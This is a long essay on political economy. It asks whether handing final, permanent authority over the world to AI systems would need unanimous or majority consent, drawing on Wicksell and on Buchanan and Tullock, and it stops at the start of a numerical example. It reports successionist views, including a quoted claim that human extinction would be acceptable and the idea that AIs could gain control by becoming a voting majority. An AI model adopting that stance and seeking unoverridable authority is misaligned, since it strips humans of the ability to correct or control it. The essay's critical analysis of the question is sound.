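# Ceding the World to AI: Unanimity for Choosing Rules and Majority Rule for Choosing Policies

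## What handing the world to AI would mean, and why the voting rule matters

AI succession, or handover, is the transfer of final authority over the world from humans to AI systems, whether or not people go on living under it. A few computer scientists have welcomed the idea for decades. In 2026, the companies that build the most capable AI began openly disagreeing about it. Some supporters want it to happen with people's agreement, so they have to say how much agreement is enough.

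The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave a general answer to that kind of question in the early 1960s, building on the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell's work from 1896. They held that people should choose the rules of collective decision unanimously and may then let majorities decide within those rules. They were thinking of taxes, public works and constitutions. If their reasoning applies to a handover at all, the vote required depends on whether a handover is more like a new rule or a new policy.

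### Who wants a handover

The most radical supporters are the "AI successionists", a subculture described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). They regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would give it the world even if people then died out. In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that they would want it to replace them. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. One researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

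Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward), as calling succession to AI inevitable and saying "we should not resist" it. If he is right, a vote could approve the succession but not prevent it.

A milder view, that humanity should survive in comfort but entrust its direction to AI, seems to be much more common. Teslo (2026) described it in *Handing over humanity* after three weeks in San Francisco. Some people are resigned to this outcome. A researcher at one of the big laboratories told Teslo that it was not the one he preferred, but that it was much better than everyone dying. The blogger Scott Alexander, as Teslo reads him, favours it on one condition. Once people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, meaning that it had the aims they intended, Alexander would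 ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of people working in AI safety support handover. That is one observer's estimate, and "support" may well include people who are only resigned to handover.

These two camps differ on whether people survive, but both would take final decisions away from human beings. Neither camp includes the technologists Torres (2026) discusses in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*. These technologists reject AI successors and hope to become "posthumans", transformed versions of themselves that are merged with machines or uploaded to computers. Whether such beings would still be human is a separate question.

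### An argument for handing over by choice

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, written during a stay at the research group Forethought, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argued on three grounds that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. First, AIs could be more virtuous than humans, because evolution shaped human character without any moral aim, whereas designers could in principle build an AI with as much compassion or honesty as they liked. Second, superintelligent AIs would judge better on hard practical questions, such as how to divide the resources of space without wasting them in competition. Third, if technology starts to advance very fast, some decisions may be needed faster than any human can make them.

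The essay argues that the AIs that take over should keep revising their values in response to moral arguments, because a mistake about ethics could forfeit most of the future's potential value. In its example from population ethics, one theory implies that the best future might contain an enormous number of lives barely worth living, while a rival theory, which counts a new life as good only above a certain level of welfare, implies that the same future could be actively bad. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that humans would work out the right answer, or act on it if an AI told them.

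Before people hand the world to AIs, there must be strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. The AIs must also be good at philosophy, open to changing their values, stable in their preferences and far more intelligent than people, and they must have a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company. These conditions do not include any level of human consent.

Whether people consent to a handover depends partly on how it happens. People who disagree about morality might agree to let AIs decide, each side expecting the AIs to favour its own priorities. Or people might see AIs improve collective decisions, come to appreciate how often humans get things wrong, and let AIs make the most important choices. Another route, which Bentham's Bulldog thinks is among the more promising, is to give AIs political rights; they could become so numerous that they would eventually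 make nearly all decisions. Adding AIs to the electorate could leave humans permanently outnumbered without anyone ever having voted on whether AI should rule.

The essay considers the objection that this would disenfranchise people. It answers that a future without handover might disenfranchise far more beings, namely digital minds, and that humans could keep control of nearby resources as a compromise. It adds that on a number of plausible views, a decision-making system is good if its decisions are good, whether or not the public has a say. This is where it differs most from Buchanan and Tullock, who had no outside standard for judging collective decisions and looked instead to the agreement of the people bound by them.

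Bentham's Bulldog also compares handover to representative democracy, in which voters already give power to politicians. The comparison is only partly fair, because voters can dismiss a politician at the next election but couldn't vote to reverse a permanent handover.

### Who rejects it

Most Americans surveyed by Blue Rose Research opposed a world run by AI, even when asked about hopeful versions of it. Of slightly more than 2,000 adults, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 72% opposed legal rights for AI, as Teslo (2026) reported in *Building an unpopular world*. Opposition to legal rights would make it harder to hand over power by granting AI political rights. The survey covered only one country and asked about a world respondents have never seen, and their answers could shift. Still, the results show that supporters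 of a voluntary handover would have to change a lot of minds.

The heads of the AI companies reject it too, at least in public. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that executives at rival companies objected to an idea widely held at Anthropic, that people should let superintelligent systems take over some of their decisions. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta had warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post quoted by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he wrote that efficiency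 and security were never worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". Williams does not believe him, and points to Amodei's own writing and to more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic.

The denials, sincere or not, leave open which democratic process could authorize a handover. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that most AI companies know handover is unwanted, have no better plan, and talk about "doing something democratic" in the hope that a plan will turn up. His own view is that every alternative is at least as bad or would fall apart, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place. His complaint applies to Amodei's position that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". If such a process chose a handover, whether that would be enough would depend on the process, because "democratic" describes several that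 can produce different decisions. Even Teslo, a critic, asks where the consent of "most of humanity" would come in, which is a much weaker requirement than the consent of everyone.

### One vote, three rules

The standard example is a proposal that AI systems permanently take final authority over law, force and resources, while living people keep their lives and possessions. "Final" means that no human court, parliament or army could overrule the AIs, and "permanently" means that no later vote could take the authority back. The proposal excludes massacre and confiscation so that anyone who still objects is objecting to the loss of authority itself.

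A real transfer might well be gradual, but Bentham's Bulldog expects even a gradual one to involve separate, deliberate acts, such as giving AIs control of the legal system. Treating the transfer as a single vote is therefore a tolerable simplification.

Suppose every adult votes on the handover, with 80% for and 20% against, a split that is very generous to the supporters given the polling. Under simple majority rule, a proposal needs more than half the votes, so the handover passes easily. A qualified majority rule requires a set share of votes above one half and below unanimity. If that share is three-quarters, the handover passes, but it would fail if support fell to 74%, which is still a large simple majority. Under a unanimity rule, a proposal passes only if every member agrees, so the handover fails, as it would even with 99% support.

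So the same votes would give the world to AI under two of the rules but keep it in human hands under unanimity, because unanimity gives each member a veto, the power to stop a proposal alone. That power can look less absurd when the vote is 80 to 20, and more than a billion adults object, than when one unreasonable person holds up everyone else.

When a proposal fails, the status quo continues, including everyone's existing rights. The voting rule therefore determines who loses out when people disagree. Under simple majority rule, 51 people can impose a change on 49 who opposed it, whereas under unanimity one person can block a change that 99 others want. If those 99 are right about the benefits of AI rule, they lose a great deal.

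A Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, judged by each person's own preferences, so nobody has reason to block it. In the standard case, if someone in the 20% would rather live in a worse-run world that humans still govern, the handover makes that person worse off by their own preferences. It is then not a Pareto improvement, however much the majority gains, even if the 80% are right that the minority would live longer, richer and more peaceful lives under AI rule. An 80% vote cannot show that nobody loses. It also cannot show that the gains outweigh the losses, because a ballot records which option people prefer but not how much they care.

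### Agreeing on the rules before play

Still, not every decision should require everyone's agreement, since no city could repair a road that way. Buchanan and Tullock solved this by dividing collective choice into two stages. A card game is the easiest way to see how the stages fit together.

Five friends sit down to play cards for money. Before anyone deals, they agree on which hands beat which, how high the stakes can go and how to resolve disputes. Nobody knows yet what cards they will hold, so they have little reason to push for a rule that favours a particular hand, and anyone who dislikes the rules can stay out. An hour later, one of them loses badly and dislikes the result, but still pays, having agreed to the rules.

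The talk before the cards are dealt corresponds to the constitutional stage, when people choose the rules for making later collective decisions. Play corresponds to the post-constitutional stage, when they choose policies under those rules. Buchanan and Tullock arrived at this division by considering the costs a person can expect under different voting rules. Someone who loses a majority vote on a road or a tax may therefore still have consented in the sense that matters, by agreeing earlier that majorities should decide such things.

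Suppose that halfway through the evening, four of the five players vote to give the deck, the rulebook and the bank to a newcomer, who will decide from then on what the game is and whether the others have any part in running it. The fifth player objects. The four reply that everyone agreed at the start to settle disputes by majority. The fifth answers that the agreement covered only disputes within the game. Both sides have a point, and another vote would not settle the matter, because they disagree about whether majority rule applies to this decision.

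The standard case has the same structure and the same odds. If a handover is a policy, the 80% may be entitled to get their way, provided that everyone had earlier accepted majority rule for policies of that kind. If it is a choice of rules, each of the 20% has a veto. It might also be neither, since it would end human choice of both rules and policies, and then it is unclear whether either kind of consent covers it. Buchanan and Tullock wrote about human states, whose citizens go on voting after each decision, and they did not discuss AI. Any application of their theory to succession is therefore a reconstruction, which has to begin by settling which of the three a handover is and must separate their own steps from inferences they never drew.

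## Wicksell's case for near-unanimous consent

Buchanan and Tullock built on Knut Wicksell's theory of taxation. In his 1896 essay "A New Principle of Just Taxation", Wicksell argued that a community should almost never make members pay for something they do not want. He thought it a "blatant injustice" to force people to contribute to an activity that did not benefit them or even went against their interests (quoted in DBx 2017).

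Wicksell was on the political left. He campaigned for universal suffrage, free schools and birth control, and spent two months in prison for a talk that offended Christian opinion. He was not trying to shrink the state, and Thomas (2023), in *Knut Wicksell*, quotes his prediction that government would take on more work under his system. He expected much of the opposition to useful public institutions to disappear once people knew they would never bear more of the cost than they or their representatives had accepted.

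Wicksell started from the benefit principle, the old idea that people should pay for public services according to the benefit they receive. This is hard to put into practice. No official can see what a street lamp is worth to each resident, and residents have a reason to understate it, since the lamp will shine on them whatever they pay. According to Filoso (2026), in *The Impossible Unanimity*, Wicksell criticised the Italian economist Mazzola for describing a desirable balance of taxes and benefits without any means of reaching it. Wicksell proposed to reach it through a voting procedure.

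### Voting on the service and the bill together

Parliaments commonly decide on spending and taxes separately, so a member can vote for a new service without settling who will pay for it. Under Wicksell's procedure, anyone who proposes an expenditure must attach a plan for sharing its cost. Parliament then votes on the service and the plan as one package, which passes only with unanimous or nearly unanimous support. If the package fails, members can keep proposing different ways to divide the same cost. Members give their consent by voting for a package, and once it passes, the state can collect the agreed shares by force.

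Suppose a drainage scheme would cost 90 and benefit three taxpayers. It is worth 60 to Astrid, 30 to Bo and 15 to Carl.

| | Benefit | Equal share | Net gain | Adjusted share | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 60 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| Bo | 30 | 30 | 0 | 27 | 3 |
| Carl | 15 | 30 | −15 | 13 | 2 |
| Total | 105 | 90 | 15 | 90 | 15 |

With equal shares Carl loses 15, so he votes no. But the scheme is worth 105 in all, 15 more than it costs, and adjusting the shares, without changing the drains, spreads that surplus so that all three come out ahead. In a passage quoted in *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2006), Wicksell wrote that "no one can complain" if he gets a benefit that he himself considers at least as great as the price.

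If the scheme cost 120, no division would work. The three would pay at most 105 between them, so at least one would have to pay more than the drains were worth to him or her. Wicksell concluded that whenever a project promises more benefit than cost, some division of the cost should be acceptable to everyone, exactly in theory and roughly in practice. He took failure to find such a division as the "sole possible" proof that the project is not worth the sacrifice.

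Majority voting lacks this test, so it can approve a scheme that is worth less than it costs. Suppose a different scheme, also costing 90, is worth 40 each to Astrid and Bo and nothing to Carl. If each pays 30, Astrid and Bo gain 10 each and outvote Carl, who loses 30. The community then spends 90 on something worth 80. Wicksell's procedure would reject the scheme, because Carl would not agree to pay anything and Astrid and Bo would not pay the full 90 themselves.

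The same reasoning can settle how large a project should be. In 1919 Wicksell's student Erik Lindahl described a balance in which each citizen pays a personal price equal to what the last unit of the service is worth to them, and the prices together just cover its cost. Reaching this balance depends on people telling the truth about how much they value the service.

Wicksell hoped his procedure would also change how people felt about paying taxes. In the fifth chapter of his essay, he predicted that people would stop seeing taxes as burdens and come to see them as a way of getting things they could not otherwise have, and he thought nothing would do more for public spirit.

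### Why nearly everyone, and how many that is

Under full unanimity, Carl could have refused a share of 13 in the hope of paying 1. Wicksell knew this danger. Thomas lists five sources of political injustice that worried him, including obstruction by a minority with a veto, the tyranny of accidental majorities and the excessive influence of the rich. The danger also weakens Wicksell's "sole possible" proof, since a package may fail because someone is bluffing. Later theorists confirmed that the problem is hard to solve. As Filoso recounts, Green and Laffont showed that no rule for choosing public goods can always pick the efficient outcome, make honesty everyone's best strategy and balance the budget.

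According to Wagner's *Knut Wicksell and Contemporary Political Economy*, Wicksell therefore kept unanimity as a principle but accepted approximate unanimity as a working rule. Wagner compares choosing a threshold to a statistical test, which can go wrong in two ways. A parliament can approve a project that is not worth its cost to taxpayers, or fail to approve one that is. If the required vote is lowered, parliament will miss fewer worthwhile projects but approve more wasteful ones.

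Later writers disagree about which fractions Wicksell had in mind. Wagner gives three-quarters and seven-eighths as illustrations. The encyclopedia entry *Wicksell, Knut* gives the same two, but its wording is so close to Wagner's that it adds little independent support. Filoso also lists five-eighths. None of them cites a page of the essay for the figures. A five-eighths rule would hardly be near-unanimous, since it would let the state charge three taxpayers in every eight for something they had rejected. The two higher fractions fit the idea better, though even they seem to have been examples rather than a fixed requirement.

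Wicksell's near-unanimity requirement applied to votes by members of parliament. He assumed that proportional representation could produce a parliament resembling the Swedish population, so that near-unanimity among its members would approximate near-unanimity in the country. The requirement protected a lone taxpayer only to the extent that some party shared his or her objection.

Wicksell also made an exception for spending that the state already owes to third parties, such as interest on an existing loan. In his seventh chapter, he says that the rule cannot apply to such spending because the debate can end only in approval. A supporter of AI succession could not easily use this exception, because humanity has made no prior commitment to give AI systems authority over the world.

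### Consent from an unjust starting point

Wicksell thought unanimous consent could make a tax just only if the existing distribution of property was already just, because it made no sense to him to speak of "a just part of an unjust whole". Similarly, a fair exchange between a rich landowner and a starving tenant may only confirm an unfair division of land. To make the distribution just, Wicksell favoured land reform and inheritance taxes so heavy that Thomas calls them confiscatory.

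But rich people would presumably vote against losing their estates, and under unanimity they could block the reforms that are supposed to come first. Filoso concludes that Wicksell left this problem unsolved. Wicksell seems to have been less troubled by it, since he introduces his chapter on taxation as social policy by calling its subject only an apparent exception to the demand for unanimity. One could defend that claim by arguing that people have no right to veto the loss of what was never justly theirs, but this defence needs a standard of just ownership that does not itself come from unanimous agreement.

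His two best-known followers each gave something up to deal with the problem. Richard Musgrave, an economist trained in Germany, divided public finance into branches. One would correct the distribution of income and wealth through compulsory taxes based on ability to pay. Another would then provide public services along Wicksell's lines, with people paying according to how much they benefited. This made a just distribution possible, but Musgrave had to give up unanimous consent to the taxes that produced it.

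Buchanan came across Wicksell's essay in the 1940s, when most economists saw no need to connect what taxpayers paid with what they received, and he translated it into English, according to Econlib. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), he and Tullock moved the demand for unanimity from individual taxes to the choice of rules. Wagner, in his retrospective on the book, counts only three citations of Wicksell but considers Wicksell's statement of the tax problem central to the book. Filoso reads Buchanan as turning unanimity into a test of efficiency and treating justice as whatever a fair procedure produced. Buchanan no longer required, as Wicksell had, that property already be justly distributed.

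*The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* notes that scholars generally consider the two readings "radically different", although both men agreed that economists must study the rules by which societies decide. It also presents Wicksell as mainly concerned with how to finance public spending once the balance between public and private activity was settled. This view is hard to reconcile with the passage where he treats failure to agree on the shares as a reason to reject the spending itself.

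Wicksell's insistence on a fair starting point counts against Buchanan's reading. *Wicksell's Social Philosophy and his Unanimity Rule* (Johnson, 2010) draws on Wicksell's pamphlets, newspaper articles and lectures as well as his academic work, and concludes that he meant the rule as a practical means to social justice. His insistence on consent counts equally against readings that keep only the redistribution. He wanted both efficiency and a just distribution, though he had no procedure that could achieve both. *Wicksell and the Scandinavian and public choice traditions* (Johnson, 2011) finds that Buchanan's followers oversimplified him by neglecting distribution, and the Swedish economists of the welfare state by neglecting efficiency.

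### A handover has no tax bill to divide

Wicksell never considered anything like AI succession, so applying his method to the standard case means extending it. The obvious difficulty is that the proposal doesn't come with a sum of money to be paid. The main burden on objectors is having to live under an authority no human can overrule.

Wicksell's adjustable tax shares protect people from paying for what they do not want, because a share can always fall to zero. If Carl pays nothing towards the drains and they do him no harm, he is no worse off, even if he thinks them a waste of money. But adjusting tax shares cannot protect people from a handover they do not want, because someone who pays nothing towards it still lives under AI rule.

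The closest comparison in ordinary politics is a public work that harms somebody, such as a main road built past a quiet house. Exempting the owner from the tax would not make up for the noise, but a payment from the other residents might. In a handover, compensation could likewise replace the adjustable tax share. Suppose Astrid values the benefits of AI government at 100 and the loss of human authority at 10. For Bo the figures are 60 and 20, and for Carl 10 and 40. Without payments, Astrid gains 90 and Bo gains 40, but Carl loses 30. If Astrid gives Carl 25 and Bo gives him 10, they gain 65, 30 and 5 respectively, so all three can vote yes.

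So the method can work for a handover if each person's loss has a price and the winners gain enough to pay it. Supporters who expect AI to create enormous wealth will think the second condition is easy to meet, but they would still have to make the payments reliable. A taxpayer charged more than the agreed share can go to court or vote for a different party. After a handover, no human institution could make the AIs honour a promise of future payments. Either the winners would have to pay in advance, or objectors to AI rule would have to trust the AIs to keep the promise.

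Things other than money could also vary from person to person. Bentham's Bulldog suggested that humans might keep control of nearby resources, and some objectors might value that control much more than money. But if humans had final authority over those resources, the AIs would not have final authority over everything, and people would be voting on a different, milder proposal. If the AIs could take the resources back, human control would last only as long as they allowed it.

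Only some of the gains and losses can be divided person by person. The supporters promise some benefits that go to individuals, such as income, and others that everybody shares, such as peace. Wicksell's method can handle shared benefits, including drains and national defence, because it requires only that people judge what a benefit is worth to them. Final authority is much harder to divide. Astrid cannot give up her part in human self-government while Carl keeps his, because Carl's vote is worth very little to him if the AIs can overrule whatever he votes for.

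Some people also object for reasons unrelated to their own losses. A woman might believe that nobody, herself included, has the right to give away humanity's control of its future. Offering her money would not address her objection, and she might take it as a bribe.

Wicksell's condition about just property raises another problem once votes can be bought. A man who accepts AI rule because the payment will feed his children has consented, but on Wicksell's principle his poverty makes that consent weak evidence that the bargain is just. A dictator who votes no may be defending power he had no right to hold. Musgrave's approach would be to correct such injustices first, by compulsion if necessary, and then seek agreement. Buchanan's would be to seek agreement starting from people's existing positions. Their disagreement is part of a wider dispute over whether consent can justify political decisions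 at all. In *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, Rae called the ideal of justifying them by consent logically unattainable.

Suppose, finally, that Carl would refuse the handover at any price. No gain to Astrid and Bo, however large, could then compensate him, so under full unanimity the handover fails. Wicksell would have to count that failure as proof that the change was not worth the sacrifice, since he allowed only Carl to judge what Carl was giving up. A supporter of the handover could fairly reply that this proof works only if every loss has a price. Without that assumption, the failure shows that Carl refuses, but not how much everyone else would have gained.

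Approximate unanimity removes Carl's veto without giving him anything in return. An 80% vote would pass under a three-quarters rule but not under a seven-eighths rule, so the uncertainty about Wicksell's fractions matters. A high threshold alone would not make the vote Wicksellian. Sixteen American states require more than a simple majority to raise taxes, including two-thirds in California and three-quarters in Arkansas, but Filoso points out that these rules apply to revenue alone. They leave out the search for terms that the minority could accept, and so would a referendum on the handover alone, even with a three-quarters threshold.

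Wicksell could tolerate a small outvoted minority because its members stood to lose a limited amount of money on one project and might be on the winning side of the next. In a handover to AI, the outvoted minority would also lose its say over all later projects. His reason for relaxing unanimity still applies to some extent, since a few holdouts could block a handover that would benefit almost everyone. But the minority would face permanent AI rule rather than an unwanted tax bill, which is a good reason to require a larger majority than he did.

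## How Buchanan and Tullock derive the best voting rule

Wicksell relaxed unanimity so that a few holdouts could not block every good project, but he had no method for deciding how far to relax it. Buchanan and Tullock supplied one by imagining a self-interested person who has to choose a voting rule without knowing which proposals will come up, and then live with the results. As the required share of votes goes up, one cost to that person falls and another rises. Tullock devised the central model and insisted on counting the rising cost, while the emphasis on unanimity came mainly from Buchanan.

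### The cost of being outvoted

External costs are the losses a person expects from decisions that others can take against their will. Economists usually applied the idea to private conduct, such as a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the sixth chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock argued that government decisions impose external costs too, for example when someone has to pay for services in another district against their will.

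These costs are highest when any one person can act for the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can order a road repair at public expense. If 1,000 taxpayers share every bill equally, a repair costing 10,000 costs the person who orders it only 10, so he will order it if it is worth 11 to him. Everyone else can do the same, and the town spends far too much on roads. The more people who have to agree to a repair, the fewer bad orders get through. The expected loss reaches zero only when everyone must agree, because nobody would knowingly consent to a change that left them worse off.

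Majority rule reduces external costs but doesn't remove them. *The Rule of Unanimity*, the book's seventh chapter, describes an oil pool with many owners, each of whom pumps oil that the others could have had. An owner with newer equipment may welcome collective limits on drilling and then lose the vote on how to divide the quotas. He may well be better off than with no limits, but the majority has still imposed a cost on him that he could have prevented with a veto.

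### The cost of reaching agreement

Decision-making costs are the time, effort and bargaining a person expects to spend in reaching a collective decision, including the value of agreements never reached. They rise slowly at first as the number of votes required increases. If a proposal needs 51 votes out of 100 and one supporter demands a special favour, the others can look for a replacement among the remaining 49. If it needs all 100, no one can be replaced, so each voter's consent becomes what Buchanan and Tullock call "a monopoly of an essential resource", and the voter can try to sell it for the entire benefit of the agreement.

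Suppose a flood wall would bring a town of 100 people a total gain of 1,000 after costs, or 10 each. Under unanimity, one resident can refuse to vote for it unless the others pay him 900. If a second resident makes the same demand, their demands add up to more than the total gain, and the town may never build the wall even though everyone wanted it. It can be hard to tell a bluffer from an honest objector, like Carl when he refused an equal share of the drainage bill, because both say the project would harm them.

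In the eighth chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock traced the problem to an ordinary trade. Two people, one with more coconuts and one with more apples, could both gain by swapping, but each hides how much he wants the other's fruit in order to get a better price. The haggling only divides a fixed gain, so for the pair as a whole it is wasted effort. With more people, each feels less responsible if the deal collapses, and so is less willing to compromise. They were not quite consistent about where this leads. In the eighth chapter they expected rational bargainers to agree eventually, perhaps after putting more effort into bargaining than the deal was worth. In the sixth they thought that unanimous agreement would normally be almost impossible, and that in large groups the time and effort needed to reach it might approach infinity.

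Buchanan and Tullock also noticed that requiring slightly less than unanimity can help a lot. Some cities allowed any 20% of nearby property owners to block an exception to the zoning rules. Under such a rule, an owner who has been offered reasonable compensation will hesitate to refuse it, because he cannot be sure that enough neighbours will join his protest. One owner can no longer hold up everyone else, but a fifth of the owners can still block a change that would really hurt them.

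Bargaining also takes more time and effort in larger groups, even when the required share stays the same, since a majority means winning over 501 people in a group of 1,000 but only 51 in a group of 100. It takes longer in mixed populations too, because people know less about one another's wishes and therefore hold out longer. Members of mixed populations also have more to fear from losing a vote, so they want a rule close to unanimity just where such a rule is hardest to operate. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that these communities should decide fewer things collectively. They thought Sweden could reasonably put many activities under collective control that India, Switzerland or the United States should leave private. They did not consider a vote by all of humanity, but it would have the largest and most varied electorate possible, so their reasoning would favour putting very few matters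 to such a vote.

### Adding the costs together

The person choosing a rule adds the two costs at each possible threshold and picks the one with the lowest total. A higher threshold gives more protection but takes more time and bargaining. Moving from unanimity to 90%, for example, can save enough bargaining to be worth the risk of sometimes being in the outvoted 10%. Each person compares only his or her own expected gains and losses over a long run of votes, so nobody has to compare one person's happiness with another's.

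This calculation does not favour simple majority. Neither cost changes suddenly as the required share passes one half, so Buchanan and Tullock saw little reason to prefer 51% to 49%. Anyone who thinks one half is special has to show that one of the two cost curves bends sharply there. Until someone does, majority rule is only one of several "practical expedients" that people adopt because unanimous agreement takes too much time and effort.

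Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013) recount in *The Value of Formalism* that the economist Dennis Mueller later proposed such a bend. If only 40 votes out of 100 are needed, 43 people can pass a road tax and 45 others can then repeal it. When the threshold is below one half, contradictory decisions can keep replacing each other, which greatly raises decision-making costs. Dougherty and colleagues reply that this need not happen. For example, four of the nine justices of the United States Supreme Court can agree to hear a case, and the other five cannot reverse them. Even where Mueller is right, his argument is only a reason not to set the threshold below one half. The best threshold could still be just above one half or much higher, depending on the costs.

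The same researchers tested the two curves by simulating 100 voters in three groups, one likely to gain from a proposal, one likely to lose and one in between. In a single yes-or-no vote, with gains and losses evenly balanced, external costs stayed roughly level until the threshold reached about 45 votes, then dropped steeply. From about 55 votes upward they were close to zero, because the proposal almost never passed. Decision-making costs were the same at every threshold, since nobody could amend the proposal to win more votes. Many supermajority rules were therefore as good as unanimity.

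If 80% of voters in a referendum on the standard case would support the handover, a seven-eighths rule protects the other 20% as fully as unanimity would, because the proposal fails under both. But people choosing the rule in advance would have to know roughly how the vote would split. If support rose to 90%, only unanimity or a rule very close to it would still protect the objectors.

When voters could consider a series of improved proposals, the best threshold for a typical voter was 95 out of 100 if the proposals improved quickly and 82 if they improved slowly. The best threshold was much lower when each round of debate was ten times as burdensome. In one unusual case, each new version helped some groups at the expense of another. Raising the threshold from 40 to 50 made that group worse off, because it delayed approval until the proposal had become more harmful to them. External costs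 therefore usually fall as the threshold rises, but Buchanan and Tullock were wrong to treat this as almost a law.

### Who chooses the rule for choosing rules

Suppose people disagree about whether a policy should need 51% or 67% of the vote to pass. They could vote on it, but they would first need a rule for that vote, then a rule for choosing that rule, and so on with no obvious end. *Choosing in Groups* distinguishes deciding on a policy, deciding how to decide, and "deciding how to decide how to decide". The last includes deciding whether the people concerned are a group at all.

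Buchanan and Tullock stopped the regress by assuming that everyone must agree at the constitutional stage. They called this "one means of escape" in chapter 1 of *The Calculus of Consent* and adopted it "without elaboration" in chapter 6. Unanimity is at least a natural place to stop. If every member of a group wants something they have the power to do, they will do it whatever their rulebook requires. Unanimous agreement therefore doesn't need another rule to authorize it, whereas any lower threshold does, because the people outvoted can ask who gave it authority over them.

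The claim that outvoted people have already consented to majority rule depends on this assumption. Buchanan and Tullock did not show that anyone had given such consent. In a note to chapter 7, they admitted that sharp differences between individuals could prevent it.

*The Axiom of Consent* (2026) sets a stricter standard for binding an outvoted minority. It accepts that unanimity may be impossible in practice but holds that any lower threshold binds some people "without their authorization", and that nobody should redefine majority rule as consent. Buchanan and Tullock would answer that everyone gave their authorization earlier, when they accepted the rule. That answer works for the card players, who agreed before the deal, but it is much weaker for people born under a constitution they never had a chance to refuse.

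Other economists have found this way of avoiding the regress too easy. Plott, in *Individual Choice of a Political-Economic Process*, observed that several scholars had phrased the question in a way that avoided the regress. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, credit Buchanan and Tullock with raising the problem but say that they "end up stepping around it". Barbera and Jackson instead ask which rules would last. They call a voting rule self-stable if no rival rule can win enough votes to replace it when the vote is held under the existing rule.

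California had a rule that failed this kind of test. Until 2000, its school bond measures needed two-thirds of the vote, but voters could change that requirement by simple majority. That year, 53.4% of them voted to lower it to 55%, a share too small to pass a school bond under either requirement.

Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, says Barbera and Jackson found that simple majority is the only stable rule when the same rule governs both ordinary votes and its own replacement. This is too broad, since Barbera and Jackson found many societies in which no rule used for both purposes is stable. Gafni also allowed rules that give people unequal power. In one version, where each voter is as likely to support as to oppose any future proposal and indifferent voters may vote either way, dictatorship is the only rule certain to survive. A dictator who alone can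 change the rules has no reason to give up power, whatever anyone else thinks. Stability can therefore help predict which rules will last, but it cannot replace the unanimous agreement that Buchanan and Tullock used to justify rules.

### Two kinds of decision

Different decisions carry different risks, so a reasonable person would not want the same voting threshold for all of them. Buchanan and Tullock divided decisions into two broad categories. The first covers decisions that "modify or restrict the structure of individual human or property rights" after the community has defined and accepted those rights. The second covers most of what governments ordinarily do, such as providing schools, police, fire prevention and mosquito control.

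In the first category, losing a vote can be ruinous. Buchanan and Tullock drew the external costs as staying high at almost every threshold and dropping only as the rule approaches unanimity. A person facing such costs will accept a lot of bargaining to get a near-veto, so decision-making costs may hardly affect the choice of rule. Their example was a change in the permitted use of a piece of land, which might need the consent of nearly all the neighbours. In the second category the stakes are lower, and the best threshold is wherever the two costs balance. Buchanan and Tullock did not say that this would be one half, and they expected a constitution to contain more than two thresholds.

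The Fraser Institute's *Constitutional Economics* says people would want a larger majority for seizing homes than for limiting billboards along a highway. It also uses the example of juries. Canada and the United States require jurors to agree unanimously in criminal trials because a conviction can ruin someone's life and a jury is small enough to make unanimity practical. Some American civil trials, where nobody faces criminal punishment, do not require unanimity.

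Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, shows that for some shapes of the cost curves, no intermediate threshold is best. If external costs fall slowly at low thresholds and quickly near unanimity, and bargaining costs rise quickly at first and then level off, the total is lowest at one end of the range. Nguyen interprets the upper end as unanimity and the lower end as leaving the matter to private choice. The second interpretation is doubtful because at the lower end of Buchanan and Tullock's diagram, any one person can act for the whole group. They considered this much more dangerous than private choice, which they accounted for separately.

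### When to leave a matter out of collective choice

People have to decide whether to vote on something at all before they ask which voting rule is best for it. In the fifth chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock began with the colour of a person's underwear, which affects nobody else, and then considered a colleague's choice of car. You may dislike the car's colour, but you would probably rather see it every day than have a committee choose everyone's car, including yours. So a choice's effect on other people is not enough to justify making it collectively.

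In their figures, 0A is the cost a person expects to bear if a matter stays out of collective choice. People should decide the matter collectively only if the total cost under the best available voting rule is lower than 0A. Traffic control almost certainly meets this condition, since a badly placed traffic light does much less harm than a city with no traffic lights. But if a decision threatens someone's basic rights, the total cost to that person may not be lower than 0A, and they may sensibly prefer to live with the existing problem.

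The comparison also depends on which voting rule is in force. An activity may be worth handing to government if two-thirds must approve each decision, but too dangerous under simple majority. Under unanimity, it may require too much haggling to be worthwhile. For a handover to AI, people would also have to settle what not handing over means, because the world would keep changing while humans kept final authority.

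### An example with numbers

Buchanan and Tullock drew their curves without measuring them. The formulas and figures below are invented to show how the parts of the theory fit together and do not come from the book.

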